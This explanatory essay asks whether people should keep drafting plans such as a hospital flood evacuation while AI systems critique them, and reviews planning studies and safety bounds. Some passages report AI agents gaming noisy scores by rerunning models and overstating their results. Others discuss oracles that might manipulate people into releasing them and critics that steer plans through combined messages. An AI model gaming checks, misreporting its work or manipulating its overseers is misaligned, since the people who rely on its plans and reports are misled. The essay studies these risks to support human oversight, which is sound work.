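# Whether humans should remain the proposers once AI planners outperform them

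## What does it mean for people to propose plans and machines to critique them?

In plan critiquing, a person drafts a plan and a computer system looks for faults in it. A plan here is a set of steps meant to reach a stated goal, written down before anyone acts on it. Researchers built the first critics in the 1980s and 1990s, for fields such as medicine, engineering design and military planning, when computers planned worse than people at most tasks. Some AI planners (the term covers any AI system that produces plans, from a route optimiser to a language-model agent) now work faster than people, and on some tasks they write better plans. Whether people should still do the drafting has therefore become a practical question.

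Suppose forecasters expect the river beside a hospital to flood in two days, so every patient has to leave. Someone must plan who goes first, in which vehicles, by which roads, to which other hospitals and with which nurses. The hospital's evacuation officer could write that plan and have an AI system look for faults in it, or an AI system could write it and the officer could look for the faults. A person signs the plan in both cases, and the ambulances might leave at the same hour, but the plan's content comes from the officer in the first case and from the AI system in the second.

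### The five roles

Planning involves five jobs, which one person can do alone or several can share. Someone sets the goal. A proposer writes the plan. A critic examines it and reports faults, risks or improvements. Someone accepts or rejects the plan, or chooses between rival plans, and someone carries out the chosen plan.

| Role | In the hospital | Human-proposes arrangement | AI-proposes arrangement |
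|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Everyone out before water reaches the access road | Person | Person |
| Proposing | Write the order of wards, vehicles and routes | Person | AI |
| Criticising | Notice that two convoys need one bridge at the same time | AI | Person |
| Choosing | Sign the plan or send it back | Person | Person |
| Carrying out | Lift, drive, nurse | People, machines or both | People, machines or both |

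In the human-proposes arrangement, the officer drafts a plan, reads the AI's critique, revises and decides. In the AI-proposes arrangement, the officer reviews the AI's draft and then changes, approves or rejects it, so one person is both critic and chooser. A plan has human authorship when a person supplied its content and not only its approval. The human-proposes arrangement is meant to secure human authorship, but may not in practice. If the AI critic attaches a correction to every fault and the officer accepts forty of them in a row, much of the plan is the machine's work, even though nobody decided to hand over the drafting. Other arrangements divide the roles differently. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, for example, AI models propose many plans, other models criticise them, and people choose.

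### How a critic works

An expert system is a program that applies rules gathered from specialists to a description of a problem and returns a solution. A critic also takes in the user's own solution. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, treats this second input as the distinctive feature of critics, which include ordinary grammar checkers. A critic also needs a model of good performance, a model of the errors to look for, and ways to detect those errors and tell the user about them.

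TraumaTIQ is a program that critiques plans for emergency surgery. Gertner (1996) describes it in *Critiquing*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, and built it on top of TraumAID, a rule-based planner for the first hours of hospital care after a stab or gunshot wound to the chest or abdomen.

TraumaTIQ first takes in the doctor's plan as a series of orders, which a nurse types into the computer along with findings and test results as treatment goes on. Many procedures need equipment from elsewhere, so the doctor often has time to cancel an order before it is carried out. The orders don't include reasons, so TraumaTIQ infers a goal for each one, preferring goals that make sense given the patient's condition.

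The program then evaluates the doctor's inferred plan by comparing it with TraumAID's. It sorts the differences into omissions, unnecessary steps, poor choices of procedure, and steps in the wrong order. It estimates how much harm each could do and drops the trivial ones. It then puts the rest into ready-made sentence templates and gives the doctor a short list of comments sorted by seriousness and topic.

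Gertner traces one real case through these steps. The patient had a stab wound in the upper abdomen and was nearly unconscious, with no outward sign of internal injury. TraumAID's rules called for exploring the wound and testing the urine for blood. The doctor first ordered a stomach tube and a chest X-ray. The only purpose TraumaTIQ had recorded for the tube was to rule out an injury to the oesophagus, a goal TraumAID had already eliminated, so TraumaTIQ classed the order as a mistake. The X-ray would make sense if air had leaked into the chest cavity, but nobody had yet checked the patient's breath sounds for this, so TraumaTIQ classed it as premature. The critique listed both as minor points. Later, TraumaTIQ flagged a repeat test, due some hours ahead, as a serious omission. Its template for serious omissions put the word "immediately" in the same sentence as the delay.

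To test TraumaTIQ's comments, Gertner ran the program on 97 real cases in which three trauma surgeons had already marked errors. It reproduced about 48% of the comments that only one surgeon had made and about 70% of those that two or more had made. Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997), in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma*, concluded that a program could produce commentary comparable to that of human experts. The surgeons' comments are a loose standard, however, because most were made by only one surgeon. The test also used finished cases, so it could not show whether reading the comments would have improved a doctor's treatment.

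The timing of a critique matters as much as its content. Irandoust describes a study in which designers had to ask for a critique and often asked too late, when the design had become hard to repair. Critics that interrupt without being asked avoid this problem, but they can break the user's concentration. An evacuation officer would want to hear about a closed bridge before planning six convoys that depend on it, but probably not about a misspelt ward name while planning them.

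### Rules or a rival plan

Critics evaluate a draft in one of two ways. An analytical critic checks it against rules and constraints without making its own plan. A differential critic makes its own plan and reports where the user's draft differs. For the hospital, an analytical critic would check that every ward has a destination, that every patient on a ventilator has a vehicle with power, and that the last convoy leaves before the road floods. A differential critic would work out a full evacuation and might report that its plan moves intensive care first, while the officer's moves it last.

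INSPECT is an analytical critic that checks plans for air campaigns. In *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, Valente, Blythe and colleagues (1999) describe how they built it with US Air Force planners, who followed a method in which every task must serve some higher objective. INSPECT looks for objectives that are disconnected from this hierarchy, timing constraints that contradict each other, and missions that none of the available aircraft can fly. It lists these problems as warnings, cautions and notes, labels familiar to pilots, and gives an explanation and suggested fixes for each.

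Valente and colleagues report that INSPECT found unintentional errors in every plan their experts wrote. The result is striking, but it comes from the tool's builders, and they give no count of the errors a careful human reader would have caught. Part of the benefit came before the program critiqued anything. It could not read free text, so the builders and planners worked out a restricted grammar for objectives, with fewer than thirty verbs. While doing this, the planners concluded that a phrase they often used, "Conduct operations", meant nothing.

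Irandoust points out that differential critics, which compare the user's plan with their own, do badly when several very different plans are sound, because they report any departure as a fault. They can also nudge users into copying the machine. They may also be poor at explaining their criticisms. ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program, could show a doctor where the two plans differed and which rules had led to its own, but Gertner notes that it could not explain what was wrong with the doctor's. JANUS, an analytical critic for kitchen design, could cite the rule that a design broke. However, analytical critics miss whatever their rules leave out, and they may have no better plan to offer. TraumaTIQ combines the two methods by comparing plans and then tolerating small departures.

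The distinction matters because a differential critic contains a planner. When the hospital uses one, the machine already has a complete evacuation plan while the officer spends hours writing another. Keeping humans as the proposers then means choosing to withhold the machine's plan, and the hospital can't justify that choice by saying the machine is unable to write one.

### The original case for critics

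Irandoust writes that critics were supposed to solve two problems with expert systems, one of which is brittleness. An expert system needs a complete and accurate description of the problem, and it fails on cases its builders didn't foresee. In design work, the problem shifts as the designer works, and a single change can make the system's whole solution useless. A critic can be useful with far less knowledge. Irandoust cites a kitchen-design critic that had only 24 rules and helped both amateurs and professionals.

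Irandoust calls the other problem the decision burden. Users of an expert system must accept or reject a solution that they did not help make and may not understand, and they are still responsible for the result. Users resisted this. The most common complaint from doctors who used ONCOCIN was that overriding its treatment suggestions was annoying, so its designers changed the program to let the doctor propose first. Doctors who tried the first version of TraumAID in an emergency room complained that its plans mostly repeated what they already intended to do, and that they could not easily pick out the parts that might improve their work. In *TraumAID*, Webber, Clarke and colleagues (1990) proposed a critique mode because it might make the system more acceptable in clinics.

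Gertner also worries about the opposite kind of user, the less experienced doctor who follows the machine's plan blindly. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees influences their final answer. It affects AI systems as well as people. Gertner's remedy was to make the doctor form a plan before seeing any advice. The doctor then doesn't see the machine's answer first, but may still anchor on his or her own draft, and so may an AI critic. Researchers have tested whether drafting first helps people catch errors in flight planning and other fields.

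### What a better planner changes

Of the reasons for having machines critique rather than plan, brittleness weakens most when the machine plans better than the person. If an AI planner can handle the cases people meet, including unusual ones, nobody has to settle for a critic for lack of a good planner. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, saw critics partly as an interim stage. People could use a critic while its knowledge was incomplete, and once its knowledge was sufficient it could solve problems itself, like an expert system. But Hagglund also held that critiquing might remain preferable even for a system expected to give the right answer, because users would accept critiques more readily.

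TraumAID had already applied that second claim. Clarke, Cebula and Webber report in *Artificial Intelligence* that an early version produced plans that ranked above those of every individual trainee tested. In *Computer‐generated trauma management plans*, Clarke, Hayward and colleagues (2002) later had surgeons judge cases without knowing which plan was the computer's. In 31 of these cases the judge had treated the patient personally, and the judges preferred TraumAID's plan to their own past care by 25 to 6. So at least one team had people draft the plans even though its planner could outperform them, if only in a narrow class of injuries. Residents in the same study could use the program but consulted it in only 40 of 97 cases and changed their management in five.

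People's reluctance to hand decisions to a machine is a weaker reason to keep humans as proposers than it seems, because users who watch a planner succeed month after month may stop minding. If they do, the argument that users won't accept a machine's plans no longer holds.

Other parts of the original case still hold when the machine is the better planner. The Air Force experts who advised on INSPECT wanted people in the loop so that human planners would understand their own plans and weigh the trade-offs, and so that the standards for judging a plan could change with the situation. Checking the machine's plans probably gets harder as it improves, because its mistakes become rarer and the reviewer becomes less qualified to spot them. Irandoust describes a paradox for users of advice-giving systems, who must monitor and sometimes overrule a machine that is presumed to be more competent than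 they are.

Having the officer draft the evacuation plan takes hours and may produce a worse plan than the machine would have written. The remaining question is whether it still catches enough errors, and leaves enough people who understand the plan and can take responsibility for it, to be worth doing.

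## At which planning tasks do AI systems now beat people?

The case for letting an AI system draft the hospital's evacuation plan depends on the system being the better planner, and "better" can mean at least five things. Speed is how long a plan takes to write. Number is how many plans the planner offers. Validity is whether a plan would work at all, using vehicles that exist and roads that are open. Quality of the best plan is how well the chosen plan would work compared with the best one a rival could write. Choice of goal is whether the planner aimed at the right thing. Emptying the hospital would be the wrong goal if moving everyone to the upper floors were safer.

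A planner can do better than people on some of these and worse on others. A system that writes 300 plans in a minute is no help if every plan sends the convoys over a bridge too weak for ambulances. A valid plan can still be a poor one. A person sets the goal whether the human or the AI proposes the plan, so the question of who should draft arises even if the AI is better only at planning towards a given goal. If it were also better at choosing goals, more of the person's jobs than drafting would be in doubt.

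### Battle plans

The US Air Force has run the most direct contests between human and AI planners. Its 2025 series of experiments was called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each experiment compared software tools with military crews on one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

In DASH-2, the task was to choose which available weapon system should attack an identified target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build their tools. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools took under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

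Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports different figures from a general on the project. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. But the general added that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. The faults were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, and a reviewer needs more expertise to catch them than to catch absurd ones.

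In one case, 70% of the tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a batch of 300 plans contains about 90 bad ones that someone has to find. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which can also be right, since the crews presumably made mistakes too. In DASH-2, then, AI clearly beat people on speed and number of plans and roughly matched them on validity.

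In DASH-3, held that September, the tools and the crews had the bigger task of producing whole courses of action, meaning sequences of steps that would carry out a commander's intent. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift. Seven teams again supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

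Most of the caveats also come from Ohlund, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave the operators an hour under pressure to solve them. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked on unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. A crew doing its usual job would probably score well above 48%.

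The 97% figure is for one tool, and the Air Force published none for the others. The company behind that tool had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" excludes this human work. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

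Some of these caveats matter less for the hospital than for the Air Force. An evacuation officer may face a flood only once in a career, on little sleep and with a lot of new information. Those conditions are closer to DASH-3's than to a normal training day's. The hospital could also prepare its data long before a flood. The gap in validity may therefore be real and important in rare emergencies.

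Neither experiment measured the quality of the best plan, however. A valid plan only meets a minimum standard. A commander carries out one plan, and a crew that gets half its options wrong may still choose a very good one from the other half. One DASH-3 operator described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. The experiments also didn't test the choice of goal, because the organisers supplied the targets and the commander's intent.

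### Research towards a fixed score

A research proposal is also a plan, a set of steps meant to answer a question. Because AI companies want to automate their own research, researchers have compared human and AI planners more often in AI research than in most fields. AI does well in these comparisons when a person has already chosen the question and a way to score the answers.

Many such tests mix planning with programming, so a model can win by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the two. A "Researcher", who is either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each run allows 40 hours of processor time. There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data for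 a language model. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each became the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ processor hours the model needs to reach the same score.

A model that takes 10 hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its interval is 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the best expert.

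The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each run's final result, regardless of how much processor time it took. That figure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. The recent jump is in how little processor time models need to reach a given result.

TasteVal is the most relevant of these tests to who should propose, because the model only planned. But Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that its tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback.

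An earlier project at Anthropic produced a much wider gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of AI agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(method's performance − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in about a week. Anthropic reports that nine agents then recovered 97% in five more days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves.

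Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. If the two researchers kept ordinary hours, they spent perhaps 80 between them, a tenth of the agents' total. Some of the agents' lead must therefore come from making more attempts rather than planning each one better. That may not matter to a laboratory that can buy agent time at $22 an hour, but it would matter to a hospital planning an evacuation. The agents could try a plan, see its score and try another, while the hospital gets only one evacuation. It could test drafts in a simulation, but a plan that scored well there might still fail if the simulation was inaccurate.

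The same issue affects a larger study with a stronger human comparison group. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, receives a score, and repeats the process for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults.

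The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance and the people closed 20%. But the human researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. In 26 of the 1,601 methods that the study monitored, an agent tried to exploit this noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

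Their other experiment compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores, though none of the agents worked without human ideas, because all had read a survey of the existing literature. Many of the agents' proposals were also similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, which came from the dominant published work.

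### Research that needs a new idea

Having a score to aim at does not always enable AI systems to match people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method they had not seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models had learned of the technique in training but still did not fully solve the task.

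Chen and colleagues' agents won and Epoch AI's lost partly because the two studies compared them with different kinds of human work. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had one untested attempt each and the agents had about 150. Epoch AI's agents were compared with a published success, but not with the many human ideas that failed that year. So AI planners can beat an expert's first draft and still fall well short of a whole field's best work.

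Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no score to optimize. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use, plus processor time. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

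The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they initially proposed closely resembled those the human authors had taken. The problems came later. The agents discarded hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with less than half their model budget spent. As instructed, they also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

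AI systems were fairly good critics and poor revisers here, which gives some support to the human-proposes arrangement, where a person does the revising. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models have improved on many tests, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Those tasks cover more than planning.

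Anthropic has also tested the smaller decisions that researchers make many times a day. For *When AI builds itself*, its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

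The 64% is weak evidence that AI plans better than people, because every moment was one where the person was known to have gone wrong. The person's step had been tried and had failed, while the model's was never tested. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments where the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *p* of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. The judge would then prefer the model's step in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all cases, which exceeds one half only if *p* is above about 0.68. The model would be the better proposer overall only for someone who goes wrong in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. This calculation is rough, since the 20% covers several models and the 64% only the best of them, but it suggests that in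 early 2026 Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for Anthropic's researchers.

### Choosing what to aim at

People picked the goal in every test that AI planners won. Anthropic writes that large gaps remain in its models' judgement about which research and engineering goals to pursue. The newest evidence from outside AI research is similar. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

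*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested both abilities together. Six models read the research literature as of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human work, with the largest gap on chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

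Picking a goal also means judging between proposals, and AI models do this poorly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model, and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

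An AI system that judges proposals poorly is also a problem when humans propose, because the AI system is then the critic. Finding faults in one plan is a different skill from choosing between two, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were good enough at finding faults to be useful. But a critic that can't tell a promising plan from a weak one may lead its user to fix small faults in a plan that should be dropped.

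The human lead in choosing goals is less certain than the lead in open-ended research, because people also decide which answers count as correct in these tests. Baig and colleagues count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with their researchers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would score badly. Estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before they discussed their ratings in pairs, and it reached 77% only after discussion and after the team had dropped the less confident and closer calls. *IdeaTaste* has a similar weakness, since its main score rewards proposals for resembling what people went on to publish. This matters less for the hospital, because whether to risk moving a frail patient depends partly on what the patients and their families want, and their own answer is the right standard for that.

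AI planners thus propose better plans than people mainly when people have already set the goal and either the planner can easily test many drafts or the problem is as new to the people as it is to the planner.

| Planning task | Where AI is ahead | Where people are ahead, or nobody has measured | Is AI the better planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weapons to targets (DASH-2) | Speed, number | Validity about equal; best plan not measured | Faster, but not shown to be better |
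| Battle plans for unfamiliar problems (DASH-3) | Speed; validity, for the best tool | Best plan not measured; crews were outside their normal training | Probably, for one step of 13 |
| Designing experiments towards a fixed score | Number, cost, best result | People chose the problem and the score | Yes |
| Inventing a method to match a field's best recent work | None shown | Best result: AI reached 15% of the human gain | No |
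| Open-ended research projects | Engineering done without help | Revising the plan, quality of the finished work | No, on two cases |
| Choosing the next step within a project | Moments when the person has gone astray | Moments when the person's move is already strong | Only for a researcher who errs often |
| Choosing which question to pursue | None shown | Choice of goal, by human standards | No |

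## What risks does human authorship reduce?

An AI planner that beats people on average can still produce a plan that serves a different aim from the one its users set, even if it isn't hostile. Developers train AI systems on scores that only approximate what people want, and a system may pursue the score instead. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents did this by rerunning a model to get a better score by chance. A reviewer has to notice where this has happened in an AI-written plan, and a plan for moving a whole hospital has many steps where the reviewer could miss it.

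There are four safety arguments for having a person draft the plan. Human drafting limits how far an AI system with wrong aims can shape the plan. The person who writes the plan understands it. The draft records what its author wanted before any machine gave advice. And everybody knows who is responsible for the result. Only the limit on AI influence is mathematically guaranteed, and the guarantee no longer holds in the most familiar version of this arrangement, where a person drafts and an AI system comments freely.

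### Picking one of eight human drafts

Suppose the evacuation officer and seven colleagues each write a plan for emptying the hospital, without AI help or seeing one another's work. An AI critic reads all eight and picks the one to use, adding no comments. Suppose also that one human draft in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that following it would kill many patients.

The critic can choose a dangerous plan only if one of the eight people wrote one. If ε is the share of human drafts that are dangerous and N is the number of drafts, the chance of that is

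1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

If each draft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous (ε) and there are 8 drafts (N), the chance that at least one is dangerous is just under 8 in 10,000. Even a critic with the worst possible motives, which would pick a dangerous draft whenever there was one, could not raise the risk above that. A more intelligent critic couldn't either, because the critic contributes nothing to any plan.

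The ceiling of Nε holds even if the eight people's mistakes aren't independent. If they all took the same course and learned the same error, dangerous drafts would cluster, and a batch of eight would be less likely to contain one. But the ceiling holds only if the critic had no influence on what the people wrote.

The risk also grows with the number of drafts. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives the same formula for a system with no bad motives. A language model writes N answers, a safety filter discards some, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. Both the filter and the scoring model make mistakes. If 1% of answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when N is 100, and at least 99% of the time when N is 500. Keeping the choice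 close to a random pick among the accepted answers stops this growth, but it can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter let through.

Human slowness therefore offers some protection, because it limits how many plans there are to choose from. Eight people might write eight evacuation plans in a day, while some of the tools in DASH-2, the Air Force's weapon-matching experiment, produced about 300 options per problem. If people wrote 300 drafts, the ceiling in the hospital example would be 3%.

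### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor worked out a more general version of this limit at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. Taylor's quantilizer is an AI system that ranks possible actions by how well they serve its stated goal, then picks at random from the top share *q* of them instead of taking the highest-ranked one. The actions come from a base distribution, for example the actions that people would be likely to take. If D(a) is how often an action occurs in the base distribution and Q(a) is how often the quantilizer picks it, then

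Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions causes at most 1/q times as much expected harm as acting at random from the base distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of picking from the top 10%, which causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and from the top 1%, which causes at most 100 times as much. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better at the stated goal.

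*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of them. The critic with eight drafts can't choose any given plan more than eight times as often as people write it, which is the same bound that applies to a quantilizer with *q* at 1/8. The critic doesn't have to pick at random, because the small number of drafts limits it instead.

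*When to use quantilization* argues that human behaviour makes a good base distribution because a teacher may forget to mention a possible failure but should not commit it often in practice. An officer might never think to tell an AI system that ventilator patients need a vehicle with power, but would rarely write a plan that puts them on an ordinary bus. Human drafts reflect requirements that nobody has stated, which a planner working only from the stated goal could miss.

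Taylor's guarantee assumes that an action's hidden consequences may be much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that without this assumption a quantilizer can lose its advantage over simply imitating people. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a robot for leaning forward, although the aim was for it to stay upright and move along. In all three tasks, systems that maximised the score exploited its flaws and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, and in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

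A critic that may only pick among drafts could be safe but add little. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws on to the extent that it is more powerful. The arithmetic supports this, because choosing among eight drafts can make any outcome, good or bad, at most eight times as likely. If one human draft in 1,000 is brilliant, even a perfect critic will find a brilliant one among eight less than 1% of the time.

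A hospital could also lose the guarantee while appearing to keep it. To save labour, it might train an AI model on its officers' past plans and let the model write the eight drafts. The ceiling would then be eight times the model's rate of dangerous drafts, which may be higher than the officers'. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained to imitate people has seen a limited number of cases, so in a new situation it can't rule out actions those people would never take. It gives these actions some small probability, and a system searching for a high score can seek them out. Cohen and colleagues proved this for an idealised imitator and found a milder version when they trained a real language model. In the idealised case, extra training data helps only extremely slowly. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when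 it is uncertain, which would make the person the proposer again in the hard cases, probably including a flood.

The guarantee also weakens if the critic can combine sections from different plans. If each of the eight plans has ten sections, and the critic can take each section from any draft, it can assemble 8^10 plans, or about 1.07 billion. Some of these combine harmless sections into a disaster, such as one draft's convoy times with another draft's bridge. The factor stays at eight only if the critic has to choose between whole plans.

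### How much a critic can do with one message

When humans propose plans, the person usually revises the plan after reading the AI system's critique, so the final plan may differ from every draft. Limiting the AI system then means limiting what it can send to the person.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed such a limit for oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. They assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its users have judged safe, such as yes or no. In one example, which closely resembles the eight drafts, people list research projects and the oracle names the one most likely to succeed. The people fund that project and a random one from the list, then reward the oracle according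 to how much better its choice turned out.

A similar limit applies to a critic even if some of its possible messages are unsafe. Take a single draft and suppose the critic can send any one of M messages about it. Let r₁ to r_M be the chance that the final plan is dangerous after each message. The largest of these can't exceed their sum, and the sum is M times their average:

largest risk ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M = M × average risk

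This is true of every draft, so it is also true on average over all drafts, even if the critic reads the draft before choosing its message. The average is the risk the hospital would run if the critic chose its messages by lottery. It can differ from the risk with no critic, because officers who receive a "fail" may hurriedly rewrite a sound plan and make it worse.

If the average risk is 1 in 10,000, the ceilings for a ten-step plan are as follows.

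| What the critic may send | Possible messages | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole plan | 2 | 2 in 10,000 |
| The number of the weakest step | 10 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Red, amber or green for each step | 59,049 | No useful limit |
| Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10^30 | No useful limit |

Three colours on each of ten steps give 3^10, or 59,049, possible messages. Multiplying that by 1 in 10,000 gives a bound of 5.9, which limits nothing because no probability can exceed 1. A hospital that wanted to keep the bound below 1 in 1,000 could let the critic colour at most two steps.

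Ten coloured labels probably couldn't lead a sensible officer into disaster. The bound covers the worst case. Without it, safety depends on how people react to what they read, which only experiments can measure.

Short messages can also combine into a longer one over several exchanges. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles, each limited to 5 bits (32 possible answers) because the users think no answer that short could be dangerous. Together, the oracles can give 1,024 different pairs of answers. If the users can't check and reward one oracle's answer before running the other, each could supply half of a dangerous message. A critic that passes or fails each of ten steps separately can also send 1,024 different messages.

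Armstrong and O'Rourke require an oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, because an oracle that cared about later events could work towards a harmful outcome through answers that are each safe. Human authors make this harder to prevent because they learn. An officer who has read an AI critic's verdicts for five years will draft with those verdicts in mind, so the critic will influence the drafts too.

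Such narrow channels make an AI much less useful. *Contest*, a call for questions to put to such oracles, acknowledges that users can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. For example, an officer who receives only "fail" has to guess what is wrong.

### When criticism becomes authorship

Most critics have far more than ten possible messages. Even TraumaTIQ, the surgical critic, filled sentence templates with the details of each case. Such variety was tolerable in the older programs because their builders could read the rules that produced every comment, but nobody can check a large language model's aims that way.

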